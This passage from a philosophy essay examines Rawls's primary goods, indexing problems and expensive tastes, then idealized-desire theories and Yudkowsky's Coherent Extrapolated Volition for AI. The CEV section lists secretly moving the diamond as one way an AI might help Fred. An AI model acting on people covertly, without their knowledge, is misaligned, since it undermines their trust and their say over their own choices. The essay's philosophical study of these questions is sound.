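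Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, defends liberals along similar lines. He distinguishes three versions of the charge that a neutral state favours individualistic lives and argues that each misreads liberal theory. He takes Rawls to want neutrality in how the state justifies its policies, not in their consequences. He argues that even people with few material ambitions need resources. For example, a group that wants to live simply in the countryside needs land that nobody else is building on. He also argues that communal life does not need the state's endorsement, because churches, clubs and other associations can judge and promote ways of life even if the state refuses to rank them.

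This is a good answer to anyone who thinks liberals must see people as isolated, but a less complete answer to Nagel. His example was of people who think a good life requires a whole society of a certain kind, which an association cannot give them. Kymlicka himself says the critics raise important questions about the relationship between state, society and culture that both sides have neglected. Tahzib (2019) goes further in *Pluralist Neutrality*, which treats consequences, justifications and intentions as three dimensions of neutrality. On that account, a policy with neutral aims but very unequal effects is neutral in some respects and not in others. Rawls could accept this description, since he called neutrality an unfortunate term for what he had in mind.

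### Which objections survive the move to citizens' needs

Rawls's revised account, which defines primary goods by citizens' needs, removes the simplest counterexamples. The socialist may not want wealth, but as a citizen she needs some income, along with freedom of speech and association, at least so that she can argue for socialism. Teitelman's charge of a hidden premise is also much weaker, because Rawls now states his ideal of the person openly and presents it as an ideal of citizenship, not a theory of human nature. In 1988 Rawls therefore described the charge of arbitrary bias towards individualism as a misunderstanding.

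Dworkin's objection about liberty is weaker too. In his reply to Hart, Rawls replaced the "most extensive" liberty with a "fully adequate scheme" of basic liberties, so the parties no longer have to want as much liberty as possible. They want particular liberties that protect the moral powers, and a liberty to pollute rivers is not one of them. But Dworkin's cases still matter for income and opportunities, since Rawls still treats having more of these as better.

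The revision seems to create a new difficulty. A citizen needs some income to develop and exercise her moral powers, but it is not clear that she needs as much as possible. Beyond a decent level, more income may serve her plans without meeting any need she has as a citizen. The difference principle still compares institutions by how large a share of primary goods their worst-off members can expect, even when that share is ample. Suppose that everyone in a prosperous town, including its poorest residents, willingly gave up a tenth of their income for quieter streets and more shared festivals. An index of income and wealth would count the poorest as worse off. Rawls later suggested that the index might include leisure, which would help in some cases, but each such addition makes the index more like a list of things people value for their own sake.

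The community that wants to live apart has a different complaint. Its members may agree that they have the capacity to revise their conception of the good, but regard using it on matters of faith as a temptation. Rawls can reply that the law does not require them to use it, and that without liberty of conscience, members who come to doubt would have no legal protection from the others. That is a strong reason for the liberty, but it does not show that the liberty is equally good for every way of life, and Rawls's argument no longer requires it to be. Rawls calls doctrines that reject constitutional democracy outright "politically unreasonable" and thinks that political liberalism can offer their adherents no further argument.

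The claim that everyone wants more primary goods, whatever else they want, is false if it means that more can never be worse for anyone. The list of primary goods is still much less partisan than an official ranking of religions or careers would be. Its best defence is that people with very different aims need most of these goods to live together as equals. This defence is stronger for the basic liberties than for an ever larger income.

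### Neutrality in AI systems

The same distinction applies to AI systems that talk to people about politics and religion. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is impossible because training data, algorithms and people's interactions with a system all introduce bias. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose techniques for approximating it.

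A developer can come fairly close to neutrality of aim by not trying to promote any party or religion and by checking that the system gives comparable help to people on opposite sides. Equal effects are harder to achieve. An assistant that sets out several views on every religious question may weaken a community whose members normally take such questions to their elders, even if it never criticises their faith. Refusing to discuss religion would avoid that effect, but it would fail a doubting member who has nobody else to ask.

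## Why Rawls compares people by their means and not by their success

Rawls compares people by their shares of primary goods rather than by how well their plans of life are going, even though he defines a person's good as the plan she would choose with deliberative rationality. He writes that his theory "does not look behind the use" people make of their rights and opportunities. If two women have the same rights, income and prospects, he regards them as equally well off for the purposes of justice, even if one has the life she wanted and the other has failed at everything she cares about.

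Rawls doesn't deny that the second woman's life is going worse. He argues that a society needs a measure its members can all recognise and check, that they cannot agree on the worth of one another's plans, and that they are responsible for their own aims.

### A measure that everyone can check

Utilitarians want institutions to produce the greatest total or average satisfaction. To judge when one person's gain outweighs another's loss, they need a numerical measure of each person's satisfaction and a way of converting one person's scale into another's. Rawls thinks we cannot leave these estimates to unguided intuition, since bias and self-interest may affect them. His difference principle requires less information. Once we have found the worst-off group, we need to know only whether a change makes its members better or worse off, not by how much.

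That advantage comes from the difference principle, so someone who applied the principle to satisfaction would have it too. Primary goods have a further advantage because the evidence about them is public. Citizens can find out whether their constitution protects freedom of religion by reading the law and watching how officials enforce it, without examining anyone's state of mind. Income and wealth are harder to measure, but people can debate the figures openly. If benefits depended on dissatisfaction, people would have a reason to exaggerate it and officials would have a reason to pry.

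Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, imagines an inspector from a "Ministry of Equality" who calls at people's homes to ask whether they are unusually happy. He points out that such intrusion would only be a reason not to enforce equal welfare fully, and would not show that welfare is the wrong thing to equalise. A government that believes welfare is what matters could still use income as a rough guide to it, because income is easier to observe.

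In *Social Unity and Primary Goods*, Rawls says that the difficulties of comparing people for purposes of justice are "moral and practical", and do not come from our ignorance of other minds. He imagines a society in which half value beauty, contemplation and the gentle care of nature, while the other half value self-discipline, risk and competition. Each half finds the other's way of life distasteful. Suppose that one citizen has spent thirty years restoring a marsh and another thirty years racing cars. Even a complete record of their thoughts and feelings would not settle whose life had gone better, because the two halves would judge the record by different standards.

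If we try to avoid this by judging each life by its own standard, we may misjudge who is better off. Suppose one woman sets out to clean a pond and succeeds, while another sets out to clean a river and cleans half of it. The first has achieved more of her plan, but few people would conclude from this alone that she is better off. Rawls thinks citizens could not reach a practical agreement on how to compare success in carrying out plans, let alone the value of the plans themselves. They can more easily agree that both women need an income and the freedom to join a conservation society.

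Rawls restricts this argument to the main institutions of society. He notes that we choose birthday presents by what our friends would like. It would be odd to give them all the same voucher on the ground that tastes differ. He also notes that we expect doctors to consider what their patients need to recover.

In *The diversity of goods*, the philosopher Charles Taylor attacks the habit of building moral theories around whatever people dispute least. He compares it to a drunk who drops his key in a dark corner and looks for it under a street lamp because the light is better there. Taylor thinks that utilitarians and theorists of an ideal contract leave out ideals such as integrity and self-government. People may value governing themselves as a higher form of life, for example, even where a benevolent despot would protect their rights equally well. This is a good warning against treating a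 list of primary goods as a complete account of what matters in politics. It is a weaker objection to using the list as a public measure, because people who have to share a standard have a reason to base it on what they dispute least. Rawls also allows that citizens may think some ways of life better than others, as long as these opinions do not affect anyone's claim to primary goods.

### Combining income and authority

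Rawls's measure has to be workable as well as public. In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, the economist Arrow (1973) objected that anyone who uses several primary goods needs an index, a single number that combines them. He thought constructing this index was in principle as difficult as comparing people's satisfaction.

Suppose the two poorest groups in a society are warehouse workers and members of small farming cooperatives. Each warehouse worker has 10 units of income and 2 of authority, while each cooperative member has 6 units of income and 5 of authority. "Authority" here means the powers that go with offices and positions of responsibility.

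| Weight of authority | Warehouse workers (10, 2) | Cooperative farmers (6, 5) | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as income | 10 + 2 = 12 | 6 + 5 = 11 | Farmers |
| Twice that of income | 10 + 4 = 14 | 6 + 10 = 16 | Warehouse workers |

If *a* is the weight of a unit of authority, the groups are equally well off when 10 + 2*a* = 6 + 5*a*, so *a* is 4/3. Anyone who gives authority more weight than that will think the warehouse workers are worse off.

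The parties in the original position face the same problem. Wolff (2013) explains in *The Indexing Problem Part One* that they can easily choose between two principles if one promises at least as much of every primary good and more of at least one. But if one promises more opportunity and less wealth than the other, they need an index, and Wolff thinks that Rawls glosses over the difficulty of constructing it.

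Rawls thinks the problem of weighting primary goods is manageable. Because the basic liberties and fair opportunity take priority, nobody has to weigh them against money. That leaves income, wealth and authority, and he argues that these need weights only for the worst-off group. We don't need an exact figure for other groups as long as we are sure they are better off, and we often can be, since they frequently have more of each good. To find the weights, we put ourselves in the position of a typical member of the worst-off group and ask which combination of goods it would be rational for her to prefer. Rawls admits that this relies on intuitive estimates.

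This works if one group has both the least income and the least authority. In the example neither group does, so we need the weights to tell which group is worst off. The answer affects policy, because a government might help the warehouse workers by giving them seats on company boards and the farmers by raising farm incomes. We also can't rely on a typical member to set the weights. A farmer who enjoys running her own affairs would give authority a high weight, while her neighbour, who is saving to become a painter, might give it almost none. If we ask them, their conceptions of the good will influence a measure that was supposed to be independent of such conceptions.

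In 1982 Rawls avoided the problem by using the "simplest form" of the difference principle, which compares people only by income and wealth. He conceded that this version presumably could not settle the choice between widely shared private ownership and democratic socialism, because that choice involves weighing income against authority and the social bases of self-respect. He also reported that the philosopher Allan Gibbard had shown that the simplest form conflicts with the Pareto principle, which favours a change that makes some people better off in their own judgment and nobody worse off. The two can conflict in cases like the town whose residents all willingly give up a tenth of their income for quieter streets. Rawls did not think the conflict serious, because his theory ranks justice above the Pareto principle.

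In *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle* (1979), Gibbard proposed doing without an index. He argued that Rawls doesn't adequately explain how to construct one, and replaced it with a partial ordering of people's prospects for opportunities, a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked. One simple partial ordering would put a group with 10 units of income and 5 of authority above both the warehouse workers and the farmers, without ranking those two against each other. We would no longer need arbitrary weights, but we couldn't say which of those two groups to help first.

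Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine several rankings into one, shows why we cannot simply look for a better formula. Suppose we can say who has more of each good but not how much more, as seems true of authority at least. The number 5 then means only "more than 2", so we could just as well write 7. But that would raise the farmers' total at equal weights from 11 to 13 and put them ahead of the warehouse workers. A ranking that does not depend on our choice of numbers must treat all cases in which one person has more income and another has more authority the same way, because renumbering can turn any such case into any other. So either the person with more income always ranks higher, the person with more authority always does, or they always tie.

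Permanent ties lead to a contradiction. The pair (10, 2) would tie with (6, 5), and (6, 5) would tie with (9, 1), so (10, 2) would have to tie with (9, 1), although it contains more of both goods. One good must therefore always take priority, so that even a tiny gain in it outweighs any loss of the other. Rawls accepts this kind of priority for the basic liberties, but it would be a strange way to compare a pay rise with a seat on a works council.

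A legislature can escape this result by deciding how much income would make up for a given loss of authority. That is a value judgement, and Arrow was right that primary goods do not eliminate these. But his claim that the two problems are equally difficult seems too strong. Citizens can debate and vote on one set of weights for a few goods, whereas comparing satisfaction would require them to learn about every person's inner life. Rawls says that the weights need not be fixed once and for all in the original position, and that later stages can fill in the details. He needs an index that is good enough for citizens to cooperate willingly. For groups as close as the two in the example, different legislatures could reasonably choose different weights.

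### Responsibility for expensive tastes

Arrow also pointed out that Rawls's measure counts two people with the same income as equally well off even when their tastes are very different. One man may be satisfied with water and soy flour, while another is desperate without old claret and plovers' eggs. Carla's taste for costly wine raises the same issue.

Rawls accepted this consequence. He replied that citizens help form their own preferences, and that people who want to compensate the wine lover treat citizens as "passive carriers of desires". Someone with modest tastes has presumably adjusted them over the years to the income she could expect. He thought it would be unfair to give her less now to spare others the results of their lack of foresight or self-discipline.

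This reply relies on what Rawls calls a social division of responsibility. Citizens as a body are responsible for maintaining equal basic liberties and fair opportunity, and for providing everyone with a fair share of the other primary goods. Individuals and associations are responsible for adjusting their aims to the share they can expect. The strength of a desire therefore gives nobody a claim on public resources, just as the strength of a conviction does not show that it is true. Someone who longs for a yacht cannot ask her fellow citizens to buy it, and they cannot reduce her fair share because they think sailing is a waste of money.

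Rawls sets conditions on holding people responsible in this way. They must be able to revise their aims in light of what they can expect, there must be a workable public measure of those expectations, and they must at least implicitly accept the ideal of the person behind that measure. His critics mainly question the first condition.

Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, distinguishes several meanings of "we are responsible for our preferences." If it means that our preferences developed entirely through factors within our control, it is always false. If it means that we can change our preferences now, it may be true, but it does not rule out compensation. Suppose a woman with expensive tastes reaches a satisfaction level of 4 while others with the same income reach 10, and she could get to 7 by making a reasonable effort to change. On this reading, she is responsible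 for 3 of the 6 missing units, and a society that wants equality still has a reason to make up the other 3.

The claim could also mean that people should regard their preferences as their own. Arneson offers a counterexample in which two poor tribes receive the same government subsidy. One uses peyote in its ceremonies, and the other uses an alcoholic drink made from a different cactus. If the price of peyote suddenly rises, the first tribe can ask for a larger subsidy while remaining wholly committed to its religion. Rawls's remark about foresight does not help here, because the tribe need not have been careless. His warning about paying for cathedrals still applies, but it concerns public peace rather than the tribe's responsibility for its beliefs.

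Cohen agrees with Rawls that a society should not compensate people for expensive tastes they have chosen to develop. But he thinks this shows only that equal welfare is the wrong goal, and does not support primary goods. An egalitarian could respond by compensating people only for shortfalls in welfare that do not result from their choices. For example, Cohen mentions people who are unusually sensitive to cold and need heavy sweaters and a lot of fuel to be comfortable. Their "taste" for warmth is expensive, but they did not acquire it through lack of self-discipline. His own proposal, equal access to advantage, would correct for any disadvantage, including low welfare, that people cannot reasonably be held responsible for.

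Cohen also finds a tension between Rawls's views on taste and on effort. Rawls declines to reward effort as such, because people's natural abilities and circumstances influence how hard they try and we cannot correct for this influence. Cohen asks why people who are only partly responsible for their effort should get no reward for it, when people who are only partly responsible for their tastes must bear the full cost of them. Rawls could answer that he treats the two cases alike, since in both he asks institutions to ignore a mixture of choice and luck that they cannot separate. His position would then be consistent, but it would depend on the need for a public measure instead of the claim that wine lovers have only themselves to blame. Cohen notes that in a 1986 typescript Rawls put less emphasis on people's control over their tastes and more on the idea that it is appropriate to hold them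 accountable.

Arneson's alternative shows what it would take to separate choice from luck. He proposes equal opportunity for welfare, where welfare is the satisfaction of the self-interested preferences a person would have after ideal deliberation. We can picture each young adult's life as a diagram of every choice she might face, with the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Two people have equal opportunity if the best series of choices open to each offers the same expected welfare, the second-best series does too, and so on. They must also be equally able to find and follow these paths, unless they are responsible for the difference in ability or better options make up for it. If they then gamble against each other and one loses everything, Arneson's principle does not require compensation.

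This ideal is more attractive than equal welfare or equal incomes, but no government could draw the diagrams. It would have to predict whole lives, and even estimate how stubbornly people would resist better preferences, because Arneson adjusts for this. He says that if someone's taste for cheap thrills is firmly fixed, a friend who wants only to advance her welfare should probably give her jug wine instead of a volume of Shelley, even if she would prefer the poetry on ideal reflection. Arneson is describing what equality would ideally require, and he says elsewhere in the paper that he is not proposing compensation for people's upbringing as a feasible policy. Rawls wants rules that citizens can apply to one another. He has good reasons not to use Arneson's ideal as such a rule, but they do not show that people with expensive tastes they never chose have no complaint.

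### "Bare persons"

Rawls's further objection to comparing people by satisfaction concerns how they would have to think about their own aims. He takes from the French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm the idea that comparisons for purposes of justice require people's preferences to be identical in some respect. We can achieve this by considering only a few things that everyone wants more of, as Rawls does with primary goods. Kolm also describes a more ambitious method, which takes whatever makes two people's preferences differ and includes it in what they are comparing. They then compare the whole situation of being someone who loves marshes and lives beside one with that of being someone who loves racing and owns a fast car. Kolm thinks their preferences must be the same at this level.

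Following Arrow, Rawls writes this shared preference as *w* = *u*(*x*, *y*). Here *w* is a person's well-being, *x* lists her circumstances, including her income and rights, and *y* lists her own features, including her talents, character and final ends. The function *u* is the same for everyone. Rawls writes his own index as *g* = *f*(*x*, *p*), where *x* contains only primary goods and *p* describes what all citizens have in common as free and equal persons, so differences in their final ends do not affect *g*.

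Suppose *u* gives the woman restoring the marsh a score of 7 and the racing driver a score of 9. Everyone in the society, including her, must then agree that his situation is better, and she must prefer being him, including having his love of racing. If she could raise her score to 8 by losing interest in the marsh and taking up go-karting, she would have a reason to do so. Rawls calls people who think like this "bare persons". They have aims and loyalties, but are ready to abandon them for any others that promise more satisfaction. Rawls quotes Arrow's own worry that reducing someone to a list of qualities denies her individuality "in a deep sense".

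Utilitarians could reply that people often want to change what they want. In *On some difficulties of the utilitarian economist*, Frank Hahn describes a smoker who has himself hypnotised to lose his taste for cigarettes and a voter who supports socialism in the hope of becoming less greedy. But these people judge some of their desires by other things they care about, not by a scale that ranks their whole lives against everyone else's. Rawls does not object to this kind of change, since one of the two moral powers he attributes to people is the capacity to revise their conception of the good.

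For the same reason, the objection does not refute extrapolation as an account of what is good for a person. Extrapolating the woman's ends means starting from what she values now and working out what she would value if she knew more and thought more carefully. She might learn that her methods were harming the birds, and change them. But if she still cared about the marsh after learning everything relevant, extrapolation would give her no reason to take up racing, however satisfied racing drivers are. Rawls could hardly reject this idea altogether, because his own definition of a person's good relies on a similar process.

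The same problem arises when someone uses extrapolated ends to divide resources, as in the last row of the table for Ada, Bruno and Carla. The example doesn't require anyone to want to trade places, but whoever divides the resources still needs a common scale, and Rawls's doubts about whether citizens could agree on one also apply.

Extrapolation can also produce bare persons if it changes people too much. Kolm says that if we apply his method to all human beings, the preference they share is "human nature". Similarly, a procedure that treated every effect of a person's upbringing as a bias to correct would remove the starting point that made her extrapolated ends her own. The woman may look after the marsh partly because she promised her father that she would. She could keep that reason however much she learned about wetlands, but not if the procedure treated family loyalty as a bias. Yudkowsky's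 proposal, in which people also grow up farther together, might come closer to removing her starting point than more information alone would.

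## How extrapolation works out what a person would want

Extrapolation stays true to what someone cares about only if it changes her in the right ways. Philosophers have tried to identify those changes since at least the nineteenth century, when the English utilitarian Henry Sidgwick asked what it means to call something good for a person. Rawls took his account of a person's good from Sidgwick, and CEV is a more ambitious version of the same idea.

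### From Sidgwick to Railton

In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick concluded that a person's existing desires show only what appears good to them. He began with Hobbes's view that a man calls good whatever he desires. This view is incomplete, because people want champagne that they know will disagree with them, and are often disappointed when they get something they longed for. They also try not to want what they can't have, so a prudent man may stop longing for great wealth without thinking it any less good.

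He then considered whether an action is good for a man on the whole if he doesn't later regret it. Sidgwick rejected this because some ways of living change what people are able to want. A man who lives "the life of a contented pig" may never regret it, although he could have been something better. Sidgwick therefore defined a man's good as what he would desire before choosing, if he accurately foresaw and could fully imagine the consequences of every course open to him.

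This formula refers only to facts about what someone would desire, and involves no separate judgement of value. Sidgwick thought it was an acceptable way to make ordinary talk about a person's good more precise, but an oddly elaborate account of what people mean by "a person's good". He thought it closer to common sense to say that a person's good is what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason.

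Rawls adopted the formula without this appeal to reason and applied it to whole plans of life. In section 64 of *A Theory of Justice*, he distinguishes the "objectively rational" plan, which a person would choose with full information and which determines her real good, from the "subjectively rational" plan, the best she can make with the information she has. Suppose a woman joins a company that looks sound in every available record, and it collapses a year later. Her plan was subjectively rational, so she has no reason to blame herself, but it was not objectively rational.

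Rawls also says that someone can examine her desires by asking where they came from. An aversion may come from one bad experience in childhood, and an urgent craving from a period of deprivation. A bad origin alone doesn't mean she should give up a desire, because it may still fit well into her plans. Rawls adds that she should give the same importance to every part of her life, keep her options open until she knows the relevant facts, and stop deliberating when further thought is no longer worth the trouble.

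Rawls thanked the philosopher Richard Brandt for the remarks on the origins of desires, and Brandt later turned this kind of scrutiny into a definition of rational desire. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he defined a desire as rational if it survives "cognitive psychotherapy", a process in which someone repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Suppose a man avoids all dogs because one bit him. His aversion is irrational if it fades after enough thought about how dogs usually behave, but rational if it persists, however odd it seems to other people.

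One difficulty for all these accounts is that being perfectly informed may itself change what a person wants. A perfectly informed person has no use for an encyclopedia, for example, but her actual self may need one badly. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton avoids this by treating the informed self as an adviser. He takes an actual person, A, and imagines a version of her, A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances. A's good depends on what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to take A's place.

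Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would upset his stomach further. Lonnie-Plus, a better-informed version of him, knows this. He also knows that Lonnie wouldn't much enjoy clear fluids but that they would help quickly, so he would want Lonnie to want them. Railton adds that the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and situation, not because Lonnie-Plus would want him to want them. The same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would give this advice.

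Yudkowsky's Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when it is in box B, is in much the same position as Lonnie. Rawls does not have to work out what such a person would choose, because he does not use success in people's plans as a public measure. He therefore did not need to list all the ways reflection can go wrong, but the designer of an AI that acts on what a person would choose would need to know them.

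### CEV for one person

The AI starts with a model of the person, which might be a complete readout of her brain or something rougher, and adds what it knows about the world. A procedure that Yudkowsky calls the "dynamic" then works out what she would want. He gives no algorithm for it, and warns that a process with that name might not find what she would want. Someone could use the name for a process that replaced her with a potted plant and read her wishes from the movement of its leaves.

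The first change is that the person knows more. Yudkowsky gives several reasons why handing Fred box A does not help him: Fred would be disappointed, he would later wish he had chosen box B, he wanted the box with the diamond all along, and he would have asked for box B if he had known. All of these reasons apply to Fred, but not all of them apply to Sidgwick's contented pig, who is neither disappointed nor regretful but might still have chosen another life if he had foreseen both lives.

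Even when the answer is clear, the AI must decide how to help. Yudkowsky points out that someone could advise Fred to change his mind, let him look inside the boxes, hand him box B, secretly move the diamond, or let him make his own mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. Which is best depends on Fred's other wishes, including how much he minds people acting without telling him.

The second change is that the person thinks faster, which in Yudkowsky's usage includes thinking better. Someone may plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but with another week's thought she would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. The extra thought lets her work out more of what follows from the goal and facts she already has.

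Next, the AI models the person as more like the person she wishes she were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve hurts people and someone must stop him. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred. Yet Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Fred would eventually learn that celestial beings are a myth, but his wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger. If the AI models Fred with less hatred, he is horrified that he ever wanted to kill Steve. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

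Information alone might not have produced this result, because Fred could know that he hates Steve and still want him dead. Railton accepts that an informed person may have interests that others find repulsive. He would call cruelty morally bad without claiming that it could never be good for the cruel person. CEV can go further in Fred's case because Fred himself wants to be different. But if Fred instead despised his own mercy and wished he had the nerve to kill, making him more like the person he wished he were could make his volition favour Steve's death more firmly. Yudkowsky hopes that most people's wishes to be better point towards kindness, but says he is not sure that extrapolation brings out the best in human nature.

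Finally, the AI models the person growing up farther with other people. People ordinarily revise their views through argument, friendship and example, so Yudkowsky does not want the AI to model what someone would decide "alone in a padded cell". Even to extrapolate one person's volition, the AI has to model the people around her as she reflects. It may leave out some influences, such as the most appealing trash television. Yudkowsky adds that the AI should extrapolate each person as she would wish, so that the designers do not impose their own taste. For example, it checks whether Fred would want a given desire to count before working out what follows from it.

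### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposed three checks on the result, though he called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

*Spread* is how far the extrapolation fails to settle on one answer. If there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow, her volition about bananas has some spread. Spread may come from real randomness, missing information or a calculation that is too hard to carry out.

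*Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when a person would refuse a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a more serious case, in which someone knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. Her later preferences are perfectly predictable, so there is no spread, but they don't settle whether she should marry.

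*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as she is now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At a short distance, she would readily agree once it was explained; at a medium distance, she would need a long education before it seemed obvious; and at a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible. Fred's choice of box B is at a short distance. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and someone asks him what code a friendly AI should have. He would need years of education to answer, different possible Freds would probably write different code, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them.

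It seems a mistake to use one measure for both how easy a conclusion is to explain and how secure the steps leading to it are. Yudkowsky jokes that someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City would move to Australia if he were nicer. He would understand that conclusion immediately, but the reasoning behind it might be very shaky. Conversely, every step of a mathematical proof may be secure and the result may still baffle most people.

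If the checks show that spread and muddle are too great, the AI leaves the question open instead of guessing and consults a programmer, or it shuts down safely. In a remark reprinted on the discussion site LessWrong, Yudkowsky said that when extrapolation could settle in several places, the AI should keep acceptable options open instead of choosing among them. Rawls similarly advises postponing a decision until the facts are clear, but his deliberator can eventually make up her own mind.

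### Why distant selves may warn more than they direct

Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's very distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the world's cheesecakes, but not a good reason to fill their lives with cheesecake. He wants positive directions to weaken much faster than warnings as distance and spread increase.

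His reason is that a warning usually rules out a small part of the possible future, whereas a direction steers people into a small part and so rules out nearly everything else. Arithmetic supports this reasoning. If someone gains *G* from following good advice and loses *L* from following bad advice, following it is worthwhile on average when the probability *p* that it is good satisfies *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or *p* > *L*/(*L* + *G*). Suppose she gains 9 by heeding a warning that is right and loses 1 by heeding one that is mistaken. The warning is then worth heeding if the probability that it is right exceeds 10 per cent. If she gains 1 by following a good direction and loses 9 by following a bad one, the probability must exceed 90 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how the same 80 per cent can be high enough to justify saving the cheesecakes and too low to justify a diet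 of them.

This argument depends on how many options a piece of advice rules out, not on whether it contains the word "don't". Warning someone against every career except medicine amounts to telling them to become a doctor. Yudkowsky suggests that future people might be horrified that we send children to school. A warning against school would change almost every childhood, so it should need much stronger evidence than a warning against destroying cheesecakes.

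When he revised the essay, Yudkowsky decided that such rules about influence might not belong in the initial dynamic, because they could make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. That worry is reasonable for a permanent rule, but caution about directions seems most useful at the start, when people would have the least reason to trust the AI's extrapolations.

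### Choosing how to present the facts

David Enoch objected in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that if a person's desires make things good for her, it isn't obvious why we should improve them before using them to work out what is good for her. We charge a watch's batteries so that it will show the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, it could never be wrong, and we wouldn't have that reason to charge it. Enoch suspected that philosophers who appeal to improved desires secretly treat desires as a way of detecting what is good independently of them.

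Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replied that we give someone information so that her preference responds to what the option would really be like. To find out which ice cream a person likes best, we let her clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order. We can do this without supposing that one flavour is best for her regardless of what she likes. This is a convincing defence of the first change in CEV, but a weaker defence of the third, because making Fred less hateful does not give him a more accurate picture of Steve's death. Fred's own wish to be different has to justify that change.

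David Velleman's *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) raises a difficulty for Sobel's defence too. Velleman argued that the same fact can be presented to someone in many forms, such as a sentence, a picture or a metaphor, and that each may affect her desires differently. Brandt wanted people to confront the facts as vividly as possible, but this does not single out one presentation, because several can be equally accurate and vivid.

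Psychologists have found such effects even with simple facts. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read the corresponding death rate. People's stated preferences also depend on the order of questions, and on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people what they prefer helps to form the preference.

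Survival rates are easy to present fairly. We can tell a patient that 90 of every 100 people survive an operation and 10 die, and she can see that these are the same fact. It is harder to decide how long she should watch a film of a painful recovery and how long a film of former patients enjoying their gardens. Showing her each in due proportion seems to require knowing how important each is to her, which is what we were trying to find out.

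CEV's rule that people choose how the AI extrapolates them does not fully answer Velleman's objection, because a person's choice of presentation may depend on how someone describes the presentations to her. An AI could still try many accurate presentations. If they all lead Fred to box B, the objection makes no practical difference. If a person's preference changes with the presentation, the AI can count the variation as spread and leave the decision to her. That is a good answer for an AI that only sometimes needs to act, but a weaker defence of Brandt, who wanted to define what it is rational to desire and would have to accept that many cases have no single answer.

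### Comparing lives from the inside

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable, in part because nobody could learn enough about every life open to her. A woman deciding whether to enter a convent can read about the daily routine, but a description may not convey what it is like to live that way for thirty years. If she can learn this only from experience, her informed self must have lived that life and all the others.

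In *Against utilitarianism*, an online outline of Sobel's argument, Gwern distinguishes two ways she might do this. She could live the lives one after another and remember them all. But then she would enter the convent with memories of being a barrister and a sailor, and could not learn what it is like for a nun who has known nothing else. Alternatively, she could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Her judgements at different stages might then conflict, and we would need a reason to trust one over the rest.

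Gwern replies that the argument assumes that the informed self must never make a mistake. No method of judging lives meets that standard, and people make rough comparisons between lives all the time. In a thesis that Gwern discusses, Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives two at a time and using a points system to deal with ties and circular rankings. In another, Anton Tupa doubts that someone needs to have lived a life to evaluate it, because knowing what something is like is not the same as judging how good it is.

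Tupa's distinction helps with lives that are fairly easy to imagine. It seems weaker when people learn to see a life's value by living it, as many religious people say of prayer. Even then, the woman's informed self may be able to rule out most options. For example, she might discover that she could never bear silence, but not whether a career in law would suit her better than one at sea.

Sobel also worried that a fully informed self might despise the actual self, or even think the actual self would be better off dead, much as someone might dread losing most of her mental powers. Gwern dismisses this as anthropomorphism, which would be fair if the adviser were an alien intelligence with no human reactions. But CEV has to predict how an improved human being would react, because otherwise its answer would not be Fred's. The AI need not feel contempt itself, but it must detect any that the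 extrapolated Fred would feel and work out whether today's Fred would want that contempt to count.

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests dealing with conflicting judgements by modelling many versions of the same person, which start from different times in her life and develop along different paths. Some of these versions form a parliament, whose members vote and trade votes. A reader's comment on the paper explains why this might be good enough for CEV. Ideal-adviser theories usually try to say what a person's good is, while CEV needs only an effective way of approximating it. The parliament would still need rules for who gets a seat, because its membership could skew its recommendations. For example, if most members had spent years in convents, it might well recommend joining one.

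### Order and starting point

Railton acknowledged that his theory requires a reasonably definite answer about what A+ would want. He argued that we often know how someone's desires would change if she learned one new fact, so we might reach A+ by adding facts one at a time. This assumes that the order in which facts are added makes no difference in the end, which he called "admittedly, a big 'if'."

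A simple model shows how extrapolation could work. Suppose Nora is choosing between a convent and a life at sea. Her preference is a number from 0 (certain she wants the sea) to 1 (certain she wants the convent), and it starts at 0.4. She spends a month in each place, and each month moves that number halfway towards the life she has just tried.

| Order | Start | After first month | After second month | Her choice |
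|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convent, then sea | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.35 | Sea |
| Sea, then convent | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Convent |

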